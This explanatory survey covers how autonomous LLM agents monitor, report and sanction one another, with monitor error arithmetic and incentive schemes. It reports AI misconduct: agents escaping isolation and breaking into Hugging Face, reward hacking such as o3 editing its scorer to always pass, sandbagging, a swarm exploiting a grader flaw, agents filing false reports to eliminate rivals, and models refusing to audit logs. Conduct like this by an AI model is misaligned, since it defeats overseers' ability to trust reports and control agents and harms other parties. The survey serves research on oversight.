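# Failure modes of peer enforcement among autonomous agents

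## What is peer enforcement, and why rely on it?

In peer enforcement, the agents subject to a set of rules uphold them by monitoring, reporting, judging or punishing one another. Human communities have long used it to manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. Researchers now study it for AI agents because companies and private users increasingly place them in shared settings where each agent pursues its owner's goal.

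*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates a typical setting, a social media platform on which marketing agents compete for attention. Each agent writes posts about a product it is given. Simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and the agent is rewarded by the number of votes it gets. Rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content, among other things. An agent that sees a rival invent a product benefit can report the rival, and the platform may then remove it, after which it earns nothing. Every agent has a motive to deceive, since a deceptive post may win more votes. Agents also have a motive to report their rivals, even those that have done nothing wrong, and the badly behaved agents in the simulation did file false reports.

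An autonomous agent is a system that makes its own decisions and acts on them to reach a goal. In older research, programmers explicitly specified an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Most agents in recent work run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text and generates output by predicting what is likely to come next. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), developers usually give the model a role, a memory, a way of planning, and tools such as web search or code execution. The paper also calls the model's knowledge a black box. Nobody can tell by inspecting an LLM which rules it will follow, so putting a rule in its instructions doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

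### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcing a rule on such agents takes four steps: observing an action, reporting it, judging whether it broke the rule, and applying a sanction. A rule, which researchers often call a "norm", requires or forbids an action. A violation is an action that breaks a rule in the agents' instructions. A report is one agent's claim that another has committed a violation. It is a false accusation if the other agent broke no rule, whether the reporter was mistaken or lying. The verifier is the model, person or procedure that checks whether a report is correct. A sanction is a penalty that follows an accepted report, such as a fine, restitution or removal. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) uses "sanction" for rewards as well as penalties.

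*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) builds on a model of enforcement with five roles. A Detector notices actions covered by a rule, an Evaluator decides whether they comply and what sanction fits, and an Executor carries out the sanction. A Controller checks whether past sanctions worked, and a Legislator revises the rules. The model has no separate role for reporting. Neither does *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026), which divides the process into monitoring, adjudication and enforcement. The omission matters little when a single body sees and judges everything. When peers do the monitoring, reporting becomes a separate act, and an agent can withhold a report or invent one.

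Designers can hand any of the steps to peers. On the simulated marketing platform, peers observe and report, and the platform removes agents. In the simplest version, the platform removes any agent that is reported, without judging the report. In a stricter version, a small LLM first reads the accused agent's recent posts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which an agent deposits a bond before taking on high-stakes work and forfeits it if an independent AI overseer confirms malicious or negligent conduct. Judging and sanctioning are centralized in that design, no matter who noticed the harm. Peers can also carry out every step without a central body, by sharing what they know about cheats and refusing to deal with them.

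Judging is the hardest step to reduce to a procedure, because some violations are justified. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) simulate road users who may cross on red to escape a fire. Their criteria for legitimacy are whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is minimal, and whether a compliant action would have had the same result.

### From norms research to institutions for LLM agents

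The idea is older than LLMs. Yan and colleagues describe three traditional arrangements from research on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact: a single authority enforces the norms, a subset of agents with special powers ("police agents") enforces them, or each agent enforces them on itself. The designer also chooses whether to make violations impossible or to allow them and penalize the agents that commit them.

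In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer have members punish agents that break the norms by ostracising them. In their simulations, complete ostracism was not always possible, but the number of victims fell substantially. In their 2009 paper, *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, an ostracised agent can no longer interact with others and loses all benefits from future dealings.

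Punishing takes effort, so agents may leave it to someone else. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Establishing Norms for Network Topologies*, study metanorms, which are rules meant to ensure that agents enforce the other rules. Yan and colleagues' programming language can express similar rules. In their example, an agent called Alice misses a deadline and incurs a fine. Another agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply the fine and is removed from the system if he doesn't. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, instead pay agents in tokens for the violations they find.

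LLM agents have brought new researchers to these problems, and Bădică and colleagues warn that the newcomers may spend their effort on questions the older field has already settled. An incident in July 2026 made the subject more urgent. In OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with this case and argues that researchers should design and test the rules of an agent population as carefully as they align its individual models. Its seven principles cover reciprocal contributions, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent judgment, criticism and correction,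 human direction, and revision of the rules themselves.

Other 2026 proposals differ on where to place enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research should address the whole system of roles, incentives and accountability. In a second paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) set out rules and sanctions in a public document. A program called the Controller enforces them centrally and records each step in an append-only log. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, calls for standard agent IDs, continuous monitoring and automated containment.

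Törnberg leaves more to peers. For example, a scientific journal for AI agents could make operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other operators' papers. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, concentrates on sanctions because they attach consequences to rules, but it denies that agent societies simply need more punishment. It also calls for sanctions to be proportional and reversible, and permanent removal cannot be reversed.

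### The case for peers

Peers are present where violations happen, whereas a central monitor usually sees only part of what goes on because observation costs money. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives the example of three robots that serve six offices under a rule against entering an occupied one. Cameras cover three of the corridors. Two robots enter an occupied office by other corridors, and the monitor detects nothing. An agent on the spot could have reported them. But relying on peers is also difficult here, because both offenders end up in the same office, where each is the most likely witness against the other. Criado and Such also show that the monitor can detect many more violations if it reconstructs the unseen moves from the ones it observed.

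The number of peers also grows with the system. Alechina and colleagues consider a service on which agents post content, where checking every post could take more resources than the service has. If each agent instead checks one post for every post it writes, the share of posts checked stays the same however many agents there are. They also assume that whoever finds a violation can supply evidence that takes almost no time to check. If so, peers can do the slow work of searching, and a central verifier only has to confirm what they find. This assumption holds well for a copied photograph, but a misleading claim about a skin cream takes longer to settle, so the verifier's workload grows with the number of reports.

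Proponents also argue that when agents on a shared platform belong to rival firms, each firm has little reason to trust a judge run by another. Törnberg warns that AI evaluators may favour particular operators and that any authority can be captured, and therefore calls for recorded decisions and independent appeals. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central oversight will always be possible, because responsibility in a large system is spread across so many agents that it becomes hard to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single supervisor is also a single point of failure. It is also a bottleneck for every decision that must pass through it.

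Some evidence suggests that agents will enforce rules without a formal scheme. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites work on large swarms of research agents in which exploitative strategies spread through shared infrastructure while other agents began whistleblowing and enforcing norms on their own.

### The case for a central monitor

A central monitor does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that of the 1,200 agents that were potential witnesses in the OpenAI incident, only a handful considered alerting the company, and none did.

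A guard that checks each action can stop a violation before it happens, whereas a peer's report often arrives afterwards. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on a workflow in which a planning agent holds a confidential file. The agent can pass the file to a specialist inside its organisation or, for a higher payoff, to one outside. The rule forbids passing it outside without approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content. With no rule and no guard, violations occurred in 46 of 384 runs. A guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions blocked prohibited attempts in 51 runs and let none through. In 44 of those 51 runs, the agent then finished the task within the rules.

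A second guard relied on the file's current label, which an ordinary file conversion could change, and it let violations through in 22 runs. Central enforcement thus fails when the enforcer relies on the wrong records. The experiment does not show that a guard is always necessary, because a detailed written rule without a guard also produced no violations in 384 runs. Since a single model made all the routing decisions, the result concerns the guard and is weak evidence of how a population of agents would behave.

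Some harms are visible only to a central monitor. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical system in which 45 agents pass requests around in circles. Each transfer looks reasonable to the agent that makes it, and only a monitor with records from all 45 can find the loop. A central monitor can also be a different kind of system from the agents it watches. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), LLMs write the code that processes data, and a separate program with fixed rules checks the results. If a faulty join multiplies the rows of a table, the output still looks plausible to an LLM, and peers built on the same model may all miss the error, but a simple row count exposes it.

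Most arguments for peer enforcement concern observing and reporting, where it helps to have many agents present. The arguments for a central body are strongest for judging and sanctioning, where consistency and independence matter more, although a central guard can also observe and block actions that pass through a channel it controls. A mixed design is therefore the natural default for a platform with many owners. Ye and Steinhardt arrive at a version of this design, as do Tomašev and colleagues. The central body still depends on peers for most of its information.

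### True and false positives

An enforcement scheme can err by missing violators or by punishing the innocent. Four outcomes are possible for each agent:

| | The scheme punishes the agent | The scheme does not punish the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent broke a rule** | True positive | False negative |
| **The agent broke no rule** | False positive | True negative |

The true positive rate is the share of violators that the scheme punishes, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent agents that it punishes. Neither rate means much alone, since a scheme that removes everyone has a perfect true positive rate. A scheme that removes agents at random has, on average, equal true and false positive rates, and Ye and Steinhardt use it as the baseline that a useful mechanism has to beat.

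*MeshHeal* (2026) reports a test on a network of two agents whose work had degraded and four healthy ones. With one pair of models, a rule with a fixed quality threshold isolated all six agents, or 100% of both groups. A method that compared each agent's scores with those of its peers isolated only the two degraded agents, or 100% of the degraded group and 0% of the healthy group. The comparison works only while the peers used as the reference are healthy. Degraded work is also easier to catch than a violation that an agent is trying to hide.

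Even low error rates can do a lot of damage. If 10 of 100 agents are violators, a scheme with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% punishes nine violators and nine innocent agents. Errors also accumulate when removal is permanent. A scheme that wrongly removes 1% of the remaining innocent agents each round has removed about 14% of them after 15 rounds, the length of Ye and Steinhardt's main simulations.

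A false accusation becomes a false positive only if the scheme accepts it, so a good verifier can keep the false positive rate low even where lying is common. Measuring either rate requires knowing which agents broke the rules. Experimenters can have a stronger model label every agent, but the operator of a live platform seldom has labels for violations that nobody reported.

Failures at any of the four steps can produce these errors:

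| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Observing | No peer sees the violation, or a peer sees it and does not recognise it. |
| Reporting | Witnesses keep silent or cover for the violator, or agents accuse innocent rivals. |
| Judging | The verifier is wrong, or several judges built on one model make the same mistake. |
| Sanctioning | The penalty is too weak to deter, or the owner replaces the punished agent with a copy. |

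## Do agents notice violations, and do they report them?

An agent can report only the violations it recognises. The most direct measurements of that ability come from tests in which AI models search the logs of other AI agents for misconduct.

### Detecting violations in agent logs

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed why such tests matter. METR, which evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them extremely long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to do much of the reading. It later warned that these agents may have made errors its staff did not catch. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

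Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, recount this episode and measure how reliable AI auditors are. They used a dataset that METR (2025) built for a similar test. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and human reviewers checked 2,690 of them. Hall and Thompson focused on two kinds of misconduct: reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

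A monitor in METR's set-up reads a transcript in chunks and gives it a score from 0 to 10. The operator decides which score triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, the monitor flags more violations but also more innocent runs. METR chose a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs, because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that threshold, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

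Hall and Thompson kept METR's instructions to the auditors almost unchanged and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and 71–81% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to audit the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have persuaded them, but a platform that relies on peer enforcement can't assume that every capable agent will agree to judge another.

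Reward hacking is easier to catch than sandbagging because it leaves traces in the agent's work, while sandbagging may look like an honest failure. In one run that every auditor flagged, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its programs so that the function always returned a pass. METR found that hiding the agent's written reasoning from the monitor made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but clearly reduced the detection of sandbagging. Monitors can miss even obvious cases. In one of METR's runs, an agent tampered with the clock so that its program seemed to run a thousand times faster than it did. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

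These rates probably overstate how well auditors detect violations. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model edit the instruction out of the reasoning. METR cautions that these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler. There were only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. The auditors could also read an agent's whole transcript, often including its reasoning, which most peers can't do. A marketing agent, for example, sees only the posts its rival publishes. Peers should therefore be worse than these auditors at detecting violations that show mainly in the reasoning. They also have to monitor each other while doing their own work.

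### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose that agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and that a monitor catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent actions. On average, it flags 9.8 violations and 49.5 of the 990 innocent actions, so about five out of six alarms are false.

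In general, if a share p of all actions are violations, the share of alarms that are correct is

p × catch rate ÷ (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate).

The same monitor looks excellent or nearly useless depending on p:

| Violations per 1,000 actions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 45 | 69% |
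| 500 | 490 | 25 | 95% |

Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly increase the share of correct alarms in the second row. The monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 1% for half of those alarms to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten. OpenTools reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study. A monitor with the rates in the example would produce that ratio if roughly 3% of the logs contained a violation. Nobody knows the true share for agents at work. METR selected many of its transcripts because they looked suspicious, and it warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate.

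Adding watchers can increase false accusations. If ten peers inspect each action, each with an independent 5% chance of flagging an innocent one, the chance that at least one peer flags a given innocent action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A platform that acts on any single report would then wrongly act on nearly 400 of the 990 innocent actions, even if every peer were honest. Requiring several reports reduces false accusations but lets more violations through.

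Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every violation, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common violations are. The arithmetic explains the difference. If the operator knows both rates, it can subtract the expected false alarms from the total:

estimated share of violations = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

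In the example, the monitor flags 5.93% of actions, and the formula gives (0.0593 − 0.05) ÷ 0.93, which is 1%. The operator learns how many violations there were without knowing which alarms were correct. However, when violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If the real rate were 6% and the operator assumed 5%, the formula would give about 2%, twice the true figure. An operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own platform, since one taken from a benchmark could easily be off by a percentage point.

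### What 100 agents did when some of them cheated

Peers, unlike auditors, usually have work other than looking for misconduct, and they must also decide what to do about violations they happen to see. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study in which they could watch agents make that decision. They had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and did not expect the agents to cheat.

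In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. An automated grader checked each submission, and the system copied every accepted proof into the library for the others to study. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt and give it no credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the grader enforced this rule.

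The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then an agent named prover-theta found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. The grader passed prover-theta's submissions, and the system put them in the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9%) used the trick and ignored the rule. Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first, then began to cheat too. Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat and took some action against it. The remaining 62% never noticed and kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left.

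Some agents that had at first obeyed the rule began cheating for practical reasons. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had a submission accepted, so honest agents kept losing problems they had already worked on. They could also see from the accepted fakes in the library that cheating had no consequences. tbreak reports that one of the agents that switched had at first feared the threat of zero credit, but later wrote that it "now appears to be a bluff".

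The whistleblowers responded in different ways. Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, filed reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test the agents' honesty, and demanded that they take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the grader, including two converts that had cheated, so an agent that reports a flaw may still exploit it.

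Only 38% of the agents in the DeepMind experiment noticed the cheating, but nearly two-thirds of those (24% of all agents) resisted it. More agents failed to notice the cheating than noticed it and failed to resist. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, no agent alerted the company. Two features of the DeepMind experiment may explain the higher rate of reporting. Cheating took problems away from honest agents, which gave them a stake in stopping it, and the agents had a feedback tool that they understood as a line to the organisers. The case study can't show which of the two mattered. It does show that agents built on one model can respond very differently, since all 100 shared the same weights and core instructions. The split also recurred in independent runs.

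The agents' protests did not stop the cheating. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. Other agents read the messages sent to them, but they could not dispute a proof, delete it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. The library kept distributing the fake proofs. Monitoring the channel during the run might not have been enough, because a person would have had to read the first complaint, confirm the flaw and halt the grader within a few minutes to save most of the problems.

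Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They recommend graduated sanctions, procedures for resolving conflicts and a say for the agents in the rules. They also observe that the open board and library that spread the trick let other agents discover it. The evidence supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. The whistleblowers clearly lacked tools, but the experiment included no run in which they had them. Letting every agent delete library entries would also have let the exploiters delete honest proofs.

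### The second-order free-rider problem

The whistleblowers also gave up their own chances of solving further problems, prover-beta by boycotting and prover-rho by leaving, whereas a successful protest would have helped every honest agent in the group. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem. A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Punishing free riders can restore contributions, but punishment benefits the whole group while burdening only those who carry it out, so each agent would rather leave it to another. Doctors who notice that a colleague is unfit to practise face a similar choice.

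Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested how language models handle this problem. They adapted a public goods game that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had run with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the members of the group, whatever each one gave. An agent's payoff from this stage is

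(20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions ÷ number of members.

With all seven agents in one group, each agent gets back 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for every token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns the most by giving nothing, even though all of them earn more if they all give everything than if none do.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between two institutions. In the sanction-free institution, the round ends once the experimenters have divided the pool. In the sanctioning institution, members can then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

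Punishment is unattractive to an individual agent. Suppose an agent spends one token to punish a free rider, which then contributes more. The punisher gets back 0.23 tokens for each extra token contributed, so it breaks even only if the free rider contributes at least 4.4 more tokens over the remaining rounds. Each of the five bystanders also receives 0.23 tokens per extra token, without spending anything on the punishment.

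Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four traditional models with models trained to reason at length before answering:

| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
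| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, in the lower half of the table, contributed less than the traditional ones, and three of the five chose the sanctioning institution less than half the time. In one round, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where no one could punish it. However, o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning institution every time, more often than GPT-4o-mini, a traditional model, so not all reasoning models avoid enforcement. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

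Joining the sanctioning institution also does not mean that an agent will punish. GPT-4o chose the institution 98% of the time and almost never punished anyone. Every model preferred rewards, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The traditional models therefore reached high contributions without showing that they would pay to penalise a violator, which peer enforcement requires. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

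The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may act differently. Two 2026 studies put other models through public goods games with punishment, but neither lets the agents choose an institution, so they don't repeat the test. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used small and medium-sized Qwen 2.5 models. Human contributions typically fall from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. They also didn't depend on how close the game was to its end, when a self-interested player has the least reason to cooperate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 open-weight models. Most of the models tested contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched the human figure by the end.

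Bin Tareaf also found that small changes in presentation can alter behaviour in such games. In a different game, one model's cooperation rate changed by 58 percentage points when the instructions listed the two actions in the opposite order. Results from abstract games are thus weak evidence of how an agent would treat a rival on a real platform, where the instructions are nothing like those in an economics experiment. But on a real platform too, the operator can't count on reports if the reporter bears the burden and others share the benefit.

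### Paying monitors in tokens

One way to get agents to monitor each other is to pay them. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes funding the payments from service fees rather than fines, because in an open system an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under another name. In the paper's example of a posting service, agents pay for each post with tokens, a virtual currency that has no other use, and earn tokens by finding violations in other agents' posts.

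Suppose first that violations are accidental and that a known share b of all submissions break the rule. A round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a post. The agent pays one token to another agent, which the system also picks at random from those below a maximum balance.
2. Every other agent that holds fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the post, and the system picks one of them at random as the monitor.
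3. If the monitor finds no violation, the post appears on the site, and the monitor earns nothing for its work.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the monitor 1/b tokens.

The reward is just large enough that a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. If one submission in five breaks the rule (b = 0.2), a monitor finds a violation in one check out of five and earns five tokens for each find. An agent must therefore keep checking submissions to keep posting.

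A random agent pays the reward, rather than the violator. Since violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, each agent pays the same on average as it would if violators paid. Moving tokens between agents also keeps the total number of tokens constant, which matters because the scheme fails with too many or too few. If every agent has plenty, none needs to volunteer, and if tokens are scarce, agents with something to post can't pay for it.

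Alechina and colleagues prove that this arrangement is an approximate equilibrium when there are enough agents and they care enough about the future. If all the others volunteer whenever they have fewer than k tokens, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by doing something else. In this equilibrium an agent checks each submission, so no violation reaches the site, a result the paper calls perfect enforcement. In another equilibrium, no agent ever volunteers and every post appears unchecked. An agent that began monitoring alone would gain nothing, so the operator has to announce the first equilibrium and get enough agents to play it.

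The proof applies to large groups, and the simulations suggest that about 1,000 agents is large enough. With an average of two tokens per agent and k set to 5, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the prediction over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it differed from the prediction by about ten times as much, which Alechina and colleagues think may be tolerable.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rule on purpose. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one, because an honest post would earn more. But monitors earn tokens only by finding violations, so they would stop checking. Agents could then break the rule safely, which contradicts the assumption that monitors catch every violation.

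Alechina and colleagues therefore choose a small rate of violations to aim for. Suppose an honest post is worth 1 to its author, and a rule-breaking post is worth κ > 1 if it gets through. After an agent submits a post, the system orders a check with probability 1 − 1/κ. A rule-breaking post gets through with probability 1/κ, so its expected value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as for an honest one. The system must check half of all posts if breaking the rule is worth twice as much as honesty, and 90% if it is worth ten times as much.

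At that rate of checking, agents are indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the system adjusts the rate to influence which they choose. Suppose the operator tolerates violations in 1% of submissions and κ is 2. If the observed share rises to 2%, the system raises the probability of a check from 50% to 75%, and honesty becomes the better choice. If the share falls below 1%, the system checks less often and cheating becomes attractive again. The operator can set the target as low as it likes but not at zero, and it deliberately keeps some violations in the system because monitors who never found one would stop looking. With a target of 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens for each violation it finds.

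These results assume that a check always reveals a violation if there is one, and that the monitor can supply proof that is quick to check. A monitor earns nothing without proof, so it has no motive to make false accusations. The results also assume that each post carries a signature identifying its author, that any agent can check any other, and that the rule forbids single actions, not patterns that emerge over many steps. Newcomers are assumed to start without tokens, so an agent can't spend its balance, leave and return with a fresh one. An agent might still let a friend's violation pass, but monitors are chosen at random, so a friend is unlikely to be picked. In a coalition of 10 among 1,000 agents, the chance that a member's monitor also belongs to the coalition is 0.9% per check.

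The first of these assumptions is the hardest to reconcile with the audits of AI logs. Alechina and colleagues note that their approach can allow for imperfect detection, but a low catch rate limits what checks can deter. If a check reveals a violation with probability r, then even when the system checks every post, a dishonest post gets through with probability 1 − r and has an expected value of κ × (1 − r). Cheating is therefore worth more than honesty whenever κ exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − r). At the catch rate of around 80% that Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging, no amount of checking deters a violation worth more than five times an honest action. At a catch rate of 98%, the limit is 50 times. To deter larger violations, the operator would have to add a penalty beyond discarding the post, and an agent that can return under a new name may escape it.

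The scheme also requires agents that respond to incentives, and Bin Tareaf's results give some reason to doubt that LLMs do. In one test, a model could accept an offered share of 100 points or reject it and receive a guaranteed 40. To maximize its points, a model would have to reject every offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models used that cutoff, and it was the only one trained to reason. The training that made some models free-ride in the public goods game may therefore also make them respond to token payments, but no one has tested this scheme with LLM agents.

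The DeepMind experiment suggests that payment could help most with detection. Its whistleblowers acted without any reward, but 62% of the agents never examined the library closely enough to find the fake proofs. A payment for each fake proof reported would have given those agents a reason to look. The evidence was also the kind the scheme requires, since prover-rho could demonstrate the flaw with a short test file. Where violations are harder to prove, as with misleading advertisements, payment may attract false accusations as readily as honest reports.

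## What happens when agents use reports as weapons?

Agents may accuse innocent rivals even when nobody pays them for reports, because an accusation may remove a competitor. The most detailed evidence comes from simulations published in July 2026 by Ye and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. They tested a platform that acts on every report and four alternatives designed to make lying less effective.

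### Three simulated environments

In each of up to 15 rounds, an agent did its work and could send a private message and report any number of other agents. Agents saw which agents the platform had banned, but not who had reported whom or whether a report had been upheld.

In the marketing environment, groups of 16, 32 or 64 agents competed for votes from 64 simulated users. Each user was an LLM playing a persona and had one vote per round.

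In the chatbot environment, the platform paired agents at random and gave each pair the same user request. Five simulated users chose the better answer, the winner earned a point, and a leaderboard showed the standings. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's usage policies, forbade things such as harmful content and privacy violations. In pilot runs, the agents seldom thought about reporting, even when an opponent's answer was clearly harmful, so Ye and Steinhardt added a line asking each agent to consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule.

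In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish, and each could take up to 100 per round. The remaining fish reproduced fastest when the lake was half full, adding about 225 fish per round, so 20 agents could each take about 11 per round indefinitely. If the stock fell below 100 fish, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned anything more. Every agent could see what the others had caught. The rules came from a United Nations code of conduct that requires sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

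### How the researchers made bad agents

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in two ways, because a harmful agent can result from an accident in training or from its owner's instructions.

To imitate an accident, the researchers finetuned Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, meaning they trained it further, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved advertising, fishing or reporting. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good agents ran on copies of the same model finetuned on good advice and secure code, so the extra training alone could not explain a difference between the two groups.

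To imitate a malicious owner, Ye and Steinhardt gave an unmodified model three hostile prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, but did not mention reporting. Another hinted that the enforcement system could help it eliminate competitors. The most explicit told it to use the report tool and invent convincing justifications. The good agents in these runs received a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations, so honest agents without such a prompt may behave differently.

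### Why agents lied in two environments and not in the third

The finetuned bad agents violated the rules far more often than the good ones in all three environments. In the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed a much larger share of false reports. One marketing agent wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few bad agents also misused private messages, for example by asking others to report a third agent or threatening to report a competitor.

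In the fishing environment, the finetuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference from the marketing and chatbot environments to the reporter's interests. A marketing agent or chatbot can lose users to any competitor, including one that follows the rules. A fishing agent loses most to agents that overfish, because they deplete the stock it depends on, so even a selfish agent has a good reason to report real violators. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishing environment too, apparently because their instructions overrode this interest.

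The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler one. The finetuned agents may have been more accurate about fishing partly because violations were easier to spot. Overfishing shows up as a number that every agent can see, whereas an agent that doesn't know a rival's product may not recognise a false claim about it.

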